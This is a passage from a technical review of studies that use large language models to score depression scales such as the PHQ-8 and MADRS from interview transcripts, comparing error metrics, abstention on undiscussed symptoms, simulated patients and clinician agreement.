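Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, kept the two stages but dropped the impersonation. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, the interview and 23 questions about "Participant", each answered from 0 to 10. Eight follow the PHQ-8, five concern language (for example, how negative the person sounds) and ten concern habits of thought such as expecting the worst. A linear regression then multiplies each answer by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

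predicted PHQ-8 = b₀ + b₁ × answer 1 + b₂ × answer 2 + … + b₂₃ × answer 23

Lee and colleagues fitted the weights on 140 DAIC-WOZ interviews and got an MAE of 2.91 points on 46 others and 2.86 on the 86 later interviews. LMIQ's MAE on the DAIC-WOZ test set was 3.46, but the model, the questions and the second stage all differed. Small changes also moved Lee and colleagues' result by almost as much as the difference between the two methods. Rewording the prompt raised the MAE on the 46 interviews from 2.91 to 3.22, and ten runs with random sampling of the model's answers gave MAEs from 2.85 to 3.45. The team also made new transcripts of the 86 later interviews and corrected them by hand, which favours its method in comparisons with studies that used the original, error-filled transcripts.

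A more informative test compared the 23 questions with a single question about how severe the person's depression was. The single answer also went through a regression, which would have corrected any constant overestimate, but its MAE was still higher, at 3.51 on the 46 interviews and 3.87 on the 86. So several questions do better than one even when both get the same kind of correction, which the LMIQ experiments couldn't establish. The eight symptom questions accounted for nearly all of the accuracy, with an MAE of 2.97 on the 46 interviews.

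Lee and colleagues also compared their symptom scores with participants' own answers to the matching PHQ-8 items, a check that LMIQ lacked. On the training interviews, seven of the eight scores correlated significantly with those answers. The exception was slowness or restlessness, which is hard to judge from a transcript. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because with 140 people a correlation of about 0.2 is enough for significance. Depressive symptoms also tend to occur together, so a score for general distress would correlate with most items.

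The regression was meant to show clinicians what each prediction was based on. But low mood, sleep, negative tone, positive tone and dwelling on the negative all correlated with the predictions at between 0.82 and 0.89 in absolute value (positive tone negatively). Because these correlations are so similar, it is hard to tell which of the five made someone's score high.

### What a trained second stage repairs

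A second stage can correct errors that are the same for everyone. If a model rates every symptom too high, b₀ offsets the excess, and the weights correct for answers that are too spread out or too bunched together. The second stage can also give little weight to uninformative questions. Llama gave 137 of the 140 training participants the same score, 8, for how much they talked about themselves, so that question could hardly distinguish them. Because a regression with several inputs weights them differently, it can also change the participants' ranking, which subtracting a constant from every total cannot do.

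The prediction can't reflect anything the model's answers leave out. If the model gives identical answers for two people, they get the same prediction, even if only one of them has lost her appetite.

Training a model to minimise average error also tends to pull its predictions towards the middle. Tang and colleagues' system, which learned from text, sound and video, scored people with totals of 0 to 4 about 2.4 points too high on average, and people with totals of 10 to 19 about 2.3 to 2.5 points too low. Its MAE was 3.30, but its sensitivity at the cut-off of 10 was only 59%. Neither Rosenman and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report sensitivity, so their low average errors don't show how many people with depression their methods would miss.

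## Scoring each symptom, including those never discussed

Rosenman and colleagues could check only totals, which can be right even when the item scores are wrong. In *AI Psychiatrist Assistant*, Greene, Blair and colleagues (2026) compared a model's score for each PHQ-8 item with the participant's own answer. Their system can also leave an item blank when the transcript has no evidence for it (abstention).

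### How the system scores an item

The system uses a language model as four agents, each with different instructions. The qualitative agent describes the person's symptoms and risk factors, and the judge agent grades that description so that it can be improved. The quantitative agent scores the PHQ-8 items, and the meta-review agent combines these results into an overall assessment.

AI Psychiatrist is an independent project that rebuilt the system from the paper. Its documentation describes a judge that rates coherence, completeness, specificity and accuracy from 1 to 5. Ratings below 4 trigger a revision, up to ten times. These details may not match the original system, because outside programmers wrote the documentation and changed parts of the design.

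AI Psychiatrist's *Clinical Understanding* sets out how the quantitative agent works. For the woman who lies awake until three most nights, the steps would be:

1. The model reads the transcript and copies out what she said about each symptom. It finds her remark about lying awake for the sleep item and nothing for appetite.
2. A second program turns the sleep remark into an embedding and compares it with embeddings of eight-line passages from other people's interviews.
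3. The program picks the two most similar passages and attaches the sleep scores that those two people gave themselves.
4. The model sees the transcript, the remark and the two scored passages, and gives a score from 0 to 3 or "N/A".

These examples make the prompt few-shot. The model could learn from them that people who talk about sleep as she does tend to answer 2 or 3. But they can't help the model score appetite, because she said nothing about it that could be used to search for similar remarks.

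Passages with similar wording can also differ in severity, since someone who can't sleep and someone who values a good night's rest are both talking about sleep. The rebuilt version has a model score the passages themselves, and the model gave the highest score for sleep problems to a bus driver who had only said that he needed his rest and felt tired.

Greene and colleagues report an item MAE of 0.796 without examples and 0.619 with them, a reduction of 22%. The meta-review agent correctly judged whether someone was depressed 78% of the time, which they describe as comparable to a human expert. This is a modest result, since labeling everyone in DAIC-WOZ as not depressed would be right about 70% of the time.

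### Denied, never raised, or mentioned without a frequency

Someone who says in an interview that he is eating normally should get 0 for appetite. Someone who never mentions food could have any score. Someone who says she has had little appetite lately probably shouldn't get 0, but she hasn't said whether this happens on several days or nearly every day.

A model's instructions determine which of these people get the same score. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Depression Symptom Estimation*, Merzougui, Dias and colleagues told their models to give 0 to any symptom that was "not clearly mentioned or implied", which scores an undiscussed symptom as if the participant had denied it. AI Psychiatrist's *Hypotheses for Improvement* (2026) describes the opposite policy. The model must not assume that an unmentioned symptom is absent, and it may give a number only when the participant's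 words indicate a frequency. Under that policy, the person who never mentions food and the woman who is off her food both get a blank.

Vague answers are common because Ellie isn't going through the questionnaire. AI Psychiatrist's *Task Validity* points out that people often mention a symptom without saying how many days it affected them in the last two weeks. A model could score more items by inferring a frequency from words like "lately" or "sometimes", but the scores would then depend more on the model's interpretation.

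Removing the interviewer's speech from a transcript increases the number of missing items, because an answer like "no, not really" is a clear denial of trouble sleeping only if the transcript includes the question.

Clinicians also confuse absence with lack of evidence. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026), 108 mostly early-career clinicians watched up to three interviews with an actor playing a patient and rated 100 symptoms as absent, present or not assessable. A panel of three experts supplied the reference ratings. Across the three interviews, the clinicians' most common rating for a symptom differed from the experts' 69 times. In 44 of those cases, the clinicians rated the symptom absent or present, while the experts considered it not assessable.

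GPT-5.1 made 84 errors when working from transcripts. In 28, it called a symptom not assessable when the experts had marked it absent. In another 33, it gave a definite rating when the experts thought there was too little information for one. Allowing a model to abstain therefore doesn't ensure that it abstains on the right items, although this test covered only three acted interviews.

### What to do with a missing item

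A hypothetical participant answers the PHQ-8 with 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 11. The interview covers interest, mood, sleep, tiredness and feeling bad about oneself (items 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6), and the model scores all five correctly. Nobody mentions appetite, concentration or movement. The five scores add up to 8, and the model's total depends on the rule for scoring the other three items.

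| Rule | Appetite, concentration, movement | Total | At the cut-off of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own answers | 2, 1, 0 | 11 | positive |
| Score silence as zero | 0, 0, 0 | 8 | negative |
| Scale up the answered items | 1.6 each | 12.8 | positive |
| Abstain | blank | 8 to 17 | undecided |

Scoring an undiscussed symptom as zero can only lower the total or leave it unchanged, compared with the person's true answers. Here it causes a missed case. Lin later measured the rule's effect across a full set of interviews.

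Scaling up multiplies the average of the answered items by eight. It gives the right screening decision here, but it would also give 12.8 if the person had no other symptoms and the true total was 8. The rule assumes that the missing symptoms are about as severe as the ones discussed. This is doubtful for movement problems, which most people who take the PHQ-8 don't report.

Abstaining on items turns the total score into a range, because each blank could be worth anything from 0 to 3. If the answered items add up to 10 or more, the person is positive whatever the blanks contain. It is much harder to be sure that someone is negative. With three blanks, worth up to 9 points, a person is certain to be below the cut-off only if all five answered items are 0. With four blanks, worth up to 12 points, even someone with 0 on every answered item could reach the cut-off.

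Another option is to estimate missing items from related ones. Gong and Guecha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026*, built an interviewing system for a different depression questionnaire, which has 21 symptoms scored from 0 to 3. They found that counting symptoms the interviewer hadn't reached as zero lowered the totals. For each missing symptom, their system checks three related ones, and if it has scored all three above 2 with high confidence, it fills the gap with their average, capped at 2. Nothing in the worked case meets that condition, so the missing appetite score would stay at zero. A looser condition would fill more gaps but also make everyone's symptoms look more alike than they are.

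### Why errors at different coverage can't be compared

The worked case also shows how abstention affects the published error. If the model scores the three undiscussed items as zero, it is wrong by 2 points on appetite and 1 on concentration, so its item MAE is 3/8, or about 0.38. If it abstains on those items, the MAE over the five answered items is 0. Its scores on the five discussed items are the same in both cases, but abstaining removes the errors from the calculation.

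Greene and colleagues' result has the same problem. AI Psychiatrist leaves blank items out of the MAE, and it reports that a version using MedGemma, a medical model from Google, lowered the MAE to 0.505 while scoring fewer items. The MAE may have fallen because MedGemma judged symptoms better or because it scored only the easier ones.

Coverage is the share of items a system scores. Greene and colleagues' headline figures don't include it. In the independent project's rerun on 41 participants, AI Psychiatrist scored 50.0% of items without examples and 48.5% with them. These figures combine all eight symptoms, so they don't show whether appetite went unscored more often than sleep. They also come from the rebuilt version, which may leave more or fewer items unscored than the original.

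The rerun didn't reproduce the benefit of examples either. Its item MAE was 0.608 without them and 0.657 with them. A likely reason is that the model rarely received any. In an earlier run, the search supplied examples for only 50 of 328 item scores, because the model often found no usable remark to search with.

A fairer comparison accounts for coverage. The usual method is to rank a system's answers from most to least confident, then calculate the error among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on. This gives a curve of error against coverage, which can be used to compare two systems at the same point, such as 40% of items. The area under this curve (AURC) summarises it in one number, where lower is better. A variant called AUGRC divides the total error by the number of all items, including blanks, rather than the number answered.

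AI Psychiatrist's *Why Few-Shot May Not Beat Zero-Shot* reports no significant difference on either measure between prompts with and without examples. Both measures depend on a useful confidence score for each answer, and a system that never scores more than half the items has no curve beyond 50% coverage. Two systems with the same coverage may also have answered different items, so it helps to compare them on the items both answered.

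Merzougui and colleagues required their models to score every item. With a single prompt and no examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average item MAE of 0.62. Greene and colleagues' system, which could skip items, had essentially the same MAE, 0.619. The two teams may not have tested the same participants, so this doesn't prove that the simpler method is as good. But 0.619 alone is no evidence that the four agents and search for examples in Greene and colleagues' system are worth the added complexity.

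### Which symptoms the models score well

Merzougui and colleagues prompted five models to score the 47 DAIC-WOZ test interviews, and also trained several models for the task. Teferra, Perivolaris and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening*, tested seven models on 100 randomly chosen interviews from the same collection. For each symptom, the table shows the average result for Merzougui and colleagues' five models when prompted without examples, and the best result from Teferra and colleagues' seven models. F1 is averaged over the four possible scores, so rare scores count as much as common ones.

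| Symptom | Item MAE (Merzougui) | F1 (Merzougui) | Best share exactly right (Teferra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of interest | 0.56 | 0.36 | 52% |
| Low mood | 0.69 | 0.39 | 55% |
| Sleep | 0.62 | 0.44 | 49% |
| Tiredness | 0.59 | 0.44 | 40% |
| Appetite | 0.88 | 0.17 | 40% |
| Feeling bad about oneself | 0.69 | 0.41 | 46% |
| Concentration | 0.80 | 0.28 | not stated |
| Slowness or restlessness | 0.36 | 0.31 | 72% |

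Sleep and tiredness have the highest F1 and appetite has by far the lowest, but even the better results are moderate. Teferra and colleagues' best model overall, GPT-4o, exactly matched the participant's own answer on only 49% of items. All the models tested are well behind current ones, which may be better at judging how often a symptom occurs but still can't recover information that nobody mentioned.

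Movement has the lowest errors, but this doesn't show that it is the easiest symptom to score, because a program could get errors that low by giving everyone a 0. If 36 of the 47 people had answered 0 themselves, such a program would have an F1 of exactly 0.217 and an MAE of 0.34, the same as Mistral 7B's. Several programs that Merzougui and colleagues trained also have that F1, and Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did no better than Mistral on MAE.

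Teferra and colleagues' results show the same problem. The team also reduced each item to a yes-or-no decision and calculated the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for a program that guesses or gives everyone the same answer. For movement, only two of the seven models scored above 0, and the better one, from the company Cohere, reached 0.50. Llama 3's results for rare symptoms were also unstable. The team ran it at 11 levels of randomness. Its F1 for sleep stayed between 0.50 and 0.77, but its F1 was 0 at six levels for appetite and at ten for movement.

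*EmoTrack* (Wu, Li and He, 2026) predicts total scores with low error but gives little information about individual symptoms. It uses a small network trained on Lee and colleagues' 23 scores together with embeddings of what the participant said. Its MAE on the DAIC-WOZ test interviews was 2.47 points, against 2.82 for Lee and colleagues' method and 3.03 for LMIQ in the same comparison. The network has a separate output for each PHQ-8 item, and the outputs add up to the total. But for these interviews, Wu and colleagues trained it only on totals, so training would not penalise a sleep output that mostly reflected low mood, as long as the sum was right.

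### How much of the error comes from silence

Appetite is the clearest case of a symptom that the interviews rarely cover, and three of Merzougui and colleagues' results fit that explanation.

All five prompted models did about equally badly on appetite, with errors between 0.81 and 0.94. On sleep, their errors ranged from 0.51 to 0.83. If the transcripts contained good evidence about appetite, the stronger models should have had clearly lower errors than the others, as they did on sleep.

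The team also tried a prompt that asked the models to reason step by step and no longer told them to score unmentioned symptoms as 0. This didn't reduce the average error on appetite either, which was 0.88 with both prompts. But the new prompt cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's error on loss of interest from 0.77 to 0.47. The transcripts evidently contained information about interest that the model had misjudged at first.

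An earlier program by Milintsevich and colleagues, trained on participants' item scores, had an appetite error of 0.69, lower than that of any prompted model. Such a program can learn how common appetite problems are and use that to make a reasonable guess when the interview doesn't cover them, whereas a prompted model that treats an undiscussed symptom as absent will score it 0.

*Guided Clinical Reasoning with LLMs* found a similar pattern using different evidence. It gave models data from fitness trackers, which record sleep and activity but not meals, along with daily mood surveys and short personal accounts. It reports an F1 of about 0.9 for tiredness and sleep problems, but the models couldn't reliably infer changes in appetite.

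Concentration is less clear, because the models' errors ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 and some models may have found evidence that others missed. Movement is hard to score for other reasons, since few people report a problem with it and a transcript doesn't show how someone moves. Merzougui and colleagues also found that models did worst on people with no symptoms or mild ones. For people with no symptoms, the errors could come from models seeing symptoms that aren't there, but not from scoring undiscussed symptoms as zero, since zero is correct.

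A simple, direct test would be to have people mark each symptom in each transcript as denied, never raised, mentioned with a frequency, or mentioned without one, and then compare a model's errors across those groups. Neither Merzougui and colleagues nor Teferra and colleagues divide their item results this way.

### Asking a follow-up question

If the transcript doesn't contain the answer, a program could ask for it. In *AgentMental*, Hu, Wang and colleagues built a system that interviews the person about all eight PHQ-8 symptoms. After each reply, one agent rates how much more information the system needs. If someone says only that they have trouble sleeping, another agent asks how often it happens or how it affects them. The system asks up to three questions per symptom. A scoring agent then scores the symptom, and a final agent reviews all the scores together.

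On the 35 DAIC-WOZ development interviews, the system's MAE for the total score was 2.51 points, compared with 3.31 without follow-up questions. Its F1 for tiredness was 0.67, compared with 0.46 for a model that read the transcript and reasoned step by step. The system also had a higher F1 than that model for appetite (0.28 compared with 0.13) and concentration (0.38 compared with 0.26).

However, Hu and colleagues had another language model play the participants and answer these questions from their transcripts. If someone never mentioned food in the real interview, the model had to make up an answer about appetite, so an improvement on that item can't come from new facts about the person.

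In the simulation, the model playing the patient may also have been given the true scores. The paper's two sample conversations start with a description of the patient that includes the true total and the true score for the symptom under discussion. If the model received this description, the follow-up questions only had to draw out a score that was already in its input.

In one of these conversations, the system also gives the right score for a doubtful reason. The simulated patient says that he "occasionally" loses interest, which suggests a score of 1. The system then asks how this affects his life, he says the effect is huge, and the system gives a 3. That matches the true score, but the PHQ-8 measures how often a problem occurs, not how much it affects the patient's life.

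In this simulation, asking about each symptom once, without follow-up questions, was no more accurate than having a model score the items directly from the transcript (an error of 3.31 against 3.29). This would be expected if the simulated patients had little information beyond what was in the transcripts.

Simulated patients can also be inconsistent. Gong and Guecha interviewed one that denied being hard on itself in one session but said in another that it was definitely harder on itself than usual. Another had a true total score of 6 out of 63, but their two systems gave it 28 and 20.

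*MAGI* (2025) describes agents that conduct the Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview, a structured diagnostic interview, and check whether each reply answers the question. It reports results from 1,002 real participants, covering depression, two anxiety disorders and suicide risk. Testing with real people makes it better evidence that such interviews are practical, though it aims to diagnose disorders rather than score PHQ-8 items. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) mentions a newer system that learns to ask about the eight PHQ-8 symptoms, but notes that evidence is still limited for expert-assessed, open-ended interviews that cover many disorders.

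A program that asks about all eight symptoms and how often each occurs is nearly administering the PHQ-8 aloud. The extra time is justified only if its scores are better than the form's, for example because the program clears up misunderstandings. Comparing its scores with participants' own PHQ-8 answers can't show this, because every difference from the form counts as an error.

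## Depression interviews conducted by trained raters

A trained rater using the MADRS asks about all ten symptoms, so symptoms go undiscussed much less often. The rater also scores the patient, which lets researchers compare a model's scores with those of a person who judged the same conversation.

Kebe and colleagues have tested the widest range of models on such interviews. The first version of their study (January 2025) covered 236 interviews. The enlarged version (April 2026) covers 541 interviews with 277 psychiatric inpatients, from a collection called CAMI (Context-Adaptive Multimodal Informatics). Each interview lasted about half an hour, and one trained research assistant scored it. Half of the total scores were 20 or more, the usual threshold for moderate depression, so these patients were much more unwell than the DAIC participants.

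### How the models scored an interview

Speech recognition programs produced the transcripts, and an open model, Qwen 3 32B, identified the speakers. The same model then divided each transcript into segments, each with the questions and answers for one MADRS item. A model scoring sleep therefore received only the part of the interview about sleep. It didn't have to search half an hour of conversation, but it could miss a patient mentioning during the appetite questions that she had been up since four. Kebe and colleagues don't report how accurate the segments were.

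The model had to return the score "that the practitioner would likely give" for the past week, a short explanation, the line numbers of the most important remarks and the most relevant question. The prompt defined the symptom, described what scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6 mean, and included seven example segments, one for each possible score.

One patient in the first version felt sad "just a little bit", about 25 to 30% of the time, and cheered up when something good happened. On the MADRS item for reported sadness, a 2 means "sad or low but brightens up without difficulty" and a 4 means pervasive gloom, so a score close to 2 fits. Kebe and colleagues cite this as an example of an accurate assessment, in which the model identified the same details.

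The team tested 25 open models ranging in size from 0.6 billion to 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Sixteen were reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Every model scored every interview three times.

### Errors on each symptom

Qwen 2.5 72B had the lowest average item error, at 0.74 points on the scale of 0 to 6. The table compares its errors with those of a program that ignores the transcript and gives every patient the same score on each item, using the score that produces the smallest error for that item. The program's errors come from the distribution of the raters' scores, which Kebe and colleagues published.

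| Item | Qwen 2.5 72B | Same score for everyone | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent sadness | 0.94 | 1.46 | 36% |
| Reported sadness | 0.77 | 1.52 | 49% |
| Inner tension | 0.66 | 1.22 | 46% |
| Reduced sleep | 0.92 | 1.47 | 37% |
| Reduced appetite | 0.50 | 0.90 | 44% |
| Concentration difficulties | 0.80 | 1.65 | 51% |
| Lassitude | 0.71 | 1.34 | 47% |
| Inability to feel | 0.89 | 1.43 | 38% |
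| Pessimistic thoughts | 0.65 | 1.40 | 54% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.58 | 1.53 | 62% |

Reduced appetite has the lowest error, and several other strong models had an error of about 0.4 on it. Kebe and colleagues attribute this to appetite being a concrete behaviour. The error is also low partly because 68% of the appetite ratings were 0, so a program that always answered 0 would have an error of only 0.90 points. Compared with that program, Qwen did about as well on appetite as on most other items, and it did best on suicidal thoughts. Nine of the 25 models in Kebe and colleagues' table had an appetite error above 0.6, although they write that every model was below it.

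Even so, models score appetite reasonably well when a rater asks about it. They probably scored it poorly in the DAIC interviews because those interviews didn't discuss it, rather than because appetite is hard to score.

Apparent sadness, which a rater judges partly by sight, is the hardest item in both of the model's performance columns, and most of the stronger models had errors of about 1 point. The interviewer asks whether other people have commented on how the patient looks, but the answer is a poor substitute for seeing the patient.

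### Are errors below 6 points acceptable?

Kebe and colleagues call an average error below 6 points on the MADRS total "clinically acceptable" and one of 12 or more "substantial". They took these thresholds from *Clinically meaningful changes on depressive symptom measures and patient-reported outcomes*, in which Turkoz, Alphs and colleagues used clinicians' overall impressions of severity to estimate how much the MADRS score changes when a patient's condition changes noticeably. Their data came from two four-week trials in treatment-resistant depression. The thresholds therefore describe change in a patient between two visits and don't show how wrong a single rating can be before it causes harm.

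Estimates of meaningful change also vary widely. *Supporting the Primary Outcomes of the Mirai Trial* proposes 8 or 10 points, with 6 as the smallest improvement distinguishable from no change. *Efficacy of new-generation antidepressants assessed with the Montgomery-Asberg Depression Rating Scale* (Hengartner, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses 8 points for a change that clinicians notice and 5 for one that matters to patients. *Group music therapy with songwriting for adult patients with long-term depression* cites estimates of only 1.6 to 1.9 points. None of the 25 models would be acceptable by that last standard, since the best had an average error of 3.61 points.

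An average also doesn't show how many patients have large errors. If errors follow a bell curve, an MAE of 3.80 means about one patient in five has a total that is wrong by more than 6 points. With an MAE of 5.9, which would still count as acceptable, about four in ten would.

Measuring change is even harder, because it requires two ratings, and both contain errors. If the MAE is 3.80 and the errors at the two visits are unrelated, a patient who hadn't changed would appear to improve or worsen by 5.4 points on average. Errors that recur at every visit would cancel out, so the real figure could be lower. Kebe and colleagues didn't test how well the models tracked change, although many of their patients had more than one interview.

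For single items, the team divided the thresholds by ten, so the limit for an acceptable error is 0.6 points. However, ten errors of 0.6 add up to 6 only if they all go in the same direction. Qwen 2.5 72B's average item error of 0.74 exceeds this limit, but the error of its item sums was 3.80 rather than 7.4 because scores that were too high partly offset scores that were too low.

### Direct totals and item sums

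All 25 models were more accurate when the team added up their item scores than when the models gave a total directly. The table shows six of these models. F1 measures how well the totals identify patients who scored 20 or more.

| Model | Direct total, MAE | Item sum, MAE | Direct total, F1 | Item sum, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.53 | 3.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.32 | 4.57 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
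| Gemma 3 27B | 12.12 | 4.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 6.80 | 3.78 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| QwQ 32B | 21.09 | 4.03 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 50.22 | 3.98 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The largest gaps are partly due to how Kebe and colleagues scored failed answers. Some reasoning models ran out of output space before giving a score, or gave one in a form the program couldn't read. Each such answer was counted as the largest possible error, 6 points for an item and 60 for a total. This prevents a model's measured accuracy from improving when it skips difficult patients, but it also means that one failed direct total adds as much error as ten failed items.

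It is unclear how often the direct totals failed. Kebe and colleagues cite a column in their results that lists 34.7 failures for QwQ and 175.7 for Qwen 3 30B, but in every row this column is the sum of the failures on the ten items, apart from rounding. The figure for Qwen 3 30B is also too low to explain its MAE of 50. If 176 of its 541 direct totals had failed, the others would have to be wrong by about 45 points on average. The model more likely failed on most interviews. QwQ's result would make sense if it failed on about a quarter of the interviews and was wrong by about 7 points on the rest.

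Failures can't account for all of the improvement. Kebe and colleagues report no invalid answers from the nine standard models, which don't write out their reasoning first, and summing item scores still reduced these models' errors by 1.4 to 7.4 points. GPT OSS 120B, a reasoning model that almost never failed on items, improved by 3 points.

It is less certain that scoring symptoms separately caused this improvement, because the two prompts differed in other ways. The prompt for the total score listed the names of the ten items and the ranges for mild, moderate and severe depression, followed by three complete example interviews. It didn't describe what a score of 2 or 4 means on any item. The item prompts included those descriptions, more examples and only the relevant part of the transcript.

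Kebe and colleagues point out that some reasoning models added up item scores on their own when asked for a total, and still did worse. But those models also lacked the descriptions. A fairer test would give a model the full instructions for all ten items and the whole transcript, and compare the total it gives directly with the sum of its item scores.

Asking a model ten questions instead of one often made little difference to screening for patients who scored 20 or more. With ten questions, Llama 3.3's average error fell by almost 3 points, but its F1 stayed at 0.86, compared with 0.66 for flagging every patient.

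### What made errors larger or smaller

Kebe and colleagues used regression to find which conditions were associated with larger errors. One was greater severity, with roughly 0.1 points more error per item for each standard deviation increase. In the DAIC interviews, by contrast, Merzougui and colleagues' models did worst on people with mild symptoms or none. A likely reason for the difference is that patients in a MADRS interview say outright when they don't have a symptom, which makes a score of 0 easy to assign. Severe symptoms leave more room for disagreement, for example over whether a patient's sadness is a 4 or a 5.

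Larger models generally made smaller errors, but size mattered less above 8 billion parameters. Models at or below that size were often wrong by more than a point per item. Qwen 2.5 14B had the most accurate item sums of all 25 models, ahead of the 72B version.

Errors were larger for patients and items that usually drew long reasoning, probably because they were harder to score. For a given patient and item, though, errors were smaller when the reasoning was longer than usual. Kebe and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps when a case needs it. But they didn't control the length of the reasoning, so their results can't show that making a model reason for longer would improve its scores.

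They did control the instructions, using a model that comes in both a reasoning and a standard version, Qwen 3 Next. These are its average item errors:

| Prompt contains | Standard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and examples | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Descriptions only | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Examples only | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Neither | 1.15 | 0.97 |

Reasoning clearly helped only when the prompt contained neither descriptions nor examples. With full instructions, the standard version did just as well and needed less computing. Whether the descriptions or the examples matter more seems to depend on the model. In the first version of the study, removing the descriptions lowered Qwen 2.5 72B's total error slightly, from 3.69 to 3.62, while removing the examples raised it to 3.80.

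### How close the models came to human raters

Only one person scored each CAMI interview, so the first version of Kebe and colleagues' paper took its human comparison from a 2006 study by Iannuzzo and colleagues. In that study, human raters' MADRS totals had an intraclass correlation of 0.98. Kebe and colleagues report 0.96 between Qwen 2.5 72B and their own raters. For single items, the model's correlations ranged from 0.83 for apparent sadness and sleep to 0.94 for appetite, which equalled the figure for human raters.

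The intraclass correlation of 0.96 is probably too high. The first version also reports an R² of 0.84 for the same model, meaning its squared errors were 84% smaller than those from guessing the average for everyone. That R² corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.92, and at most 0.95. The team may have used a form of the statistic that describes the average of two ratings rather than a single rating, which would give 0.96. Even 0.92 is a strong result, similar to the agreement between two clinicians on the CAPS-5, though the model had the advantage of reading an interview built around the scale's own questions.

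Some of the remaining error may come from the raters, who apparently used the scale somewhat differently despite their training. In the first version, the model's errors on inner tension, pessimistic thoughts and concentration were larger for one rater's interviews, while its errors on reported sadness were smaller. The regressions in the enlarged version don't include the rater as a variable, so they can't separate a model's errors from differences between raters.

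### The MADRS Pipeline

Consistent ratings are particularly important in drug trials because the effects they look for are small. Hengartner and colleagues pooled 28 placebo-controlled antidepressant trials and found that patients on the drug averaged only 2.99 points better on the MADRS than patients on placebo. Trial companies therefore often have a second clinician listen to recordings and check the original scores.

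Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues (2026), in *The MADRS Pipeline*, describe a system to support this work. The team belongs to Clario, a company owned by Thermo Fisher Scientific, and had 1,602 trial interviews of about 40 minutes each. The interviewers had followed SIGMA, a guide that sets out the questions for each MADRS item. The system works in four steps:

1. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript that shows who is speaking.
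2. GPT-4.1 reads the whole transcript along with the SIGMA questions for one item, and gives the first and last line of each passage that covers it. It repeats this for all ten items.
3. A second model scores each segment from 0 to 6.
4. A random forest compares these scores with the clinician's and flags interviews whose ratings look doubtful.

In the second step, GPT-4.1 segmented the interviews very well, at least on the 14 that people had also segmented by hand. Its F1 was 0.98, compared with 0.62 for Llama 3.3 70B. The scripted questions make the task fairly easy, so segmentation may be less reliable in looser interviews.

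For the third step, the team trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that doesn't write text, on 1,100 interviews. For each item, it predicts yes or no for whether the score is above 0, above 1, and so on up to 5, and the number of yeses is the score. *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation* took a similar approach earlier with 65 interviews in German or Swiss German.

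On 251 test interviews, RoBERTa's total scores had an MAE of 2.96 points against the reviewing clinicians' scores. GPT-4.1, using Kebe and colleagues' prompt without examples, had an MAE of 4.04, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 had slightly higher errors. But RoBERTa and GPT-4.1 ranked patients almost equally well, with Spearman rank correlations of 0.867 and 0.849, and GPT-4.1 ranked them better on eight of the ten items. So training mainly helped RoBERTa match these clinicians' cutoffs between one score and the next.

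RoBERTa's biggest advantage was on suicidal thoughts, with an error of 0.32 points against 0.91 for GPT-4.1. Fodor and colleagues suspect that safety measures made GPT-4.1 cautious about the subject, but the other two prompted models also did poorly on this item, and it was one of the easiest for Kebe and colleagues' models. The cause may instead be the prompt. The published version has a blank for the item's name, but its definition and score descriptions are those for reported sadness. If Fodor and colleagues used the same text for every item, the models scored suicidal thoughts with the wrong instructions, and the comparison understates what prompted models can do.

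Agreement between the original and reviewing clinicians was higher than either model achieved, with a Spearman correlation of 0.963 and an intraclass correlation of 0.980 for total scores. But the clinicians weren't working independently, because the reviewer heard the same interview and could correct the first clinician's scores. This made them more likely to agree than two people who each interviewed the patient.

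If a trial used a model's scores as its result, random errors of this size would mean it needed more patients to detect the same effect. Hengartner and colleagues' difference of 2.99 points equals 0.30 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is about 10 points. By a rough calculation from that figure, the trial would need about 14% more patients with errors as large as RoBERTa's and about 26% more with errors as large as GPT-4.1's. An offset would not change the difference between the drug and placebo groups if it were the same in both.

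Fodor and colleagues want the system to support raters, not replace the clinician. They also want it to help find unreliable ratings, but it isn't yet good at this. The team had 610 interviews labelled by reviewers, 60 of them with problematic ratings. The table shows the average results for test groups of 305 interviews, about 30 of them with problematic ratings.

| Scores used to check the rater | Problematic interviews found | False alarms | Matthews correlation |
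|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing clinician | 24 | 12 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa | 8 | 36 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8 | 52 | 0.05 |

With RoBERTa's scores, the system found about a quarter of the problematic interviews, and roughly four out of five of its warnings were false. Picking the same number of interviews at random would have found about four problematic ones. The reviewers' scores work far better, partly because the reviewers based the labels on differences between their scores and the rater's. Detecting a rater's mistakes is much harder for the model than agreeing with raters in general, because trained raters rarely make large mistakes and the model's own errors are often bigger than the ones it is meant to detect.

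### ADAPTS

*ADAPTS* (Vail, Cicconet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for interviews that don't follow a fixed order. It scores two other clinician scales, the Hamilton scales for depression (HAM-D) and anxiety (HAM-A). The system gives the whole transcript, rather than segments, to a separate agent for each symptom or group of symptoms. The agent looks for relevant remarks anywhere in the interview and explains what they show before giving a score. For the HAM-D, it judges a symptom's frequency and intensity separately. Vail and colleagues left out slowness, agitation and anxious behaviour during the interview, because a rater has to see them.

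The team tested five models on 204 interviews from two sources. In 121 interviews with patients from eating disorder services, the raters merged the questions from several scales into one conversation. In the other 83, from a depression study, they went through the HAM-D and then the HAM-A.

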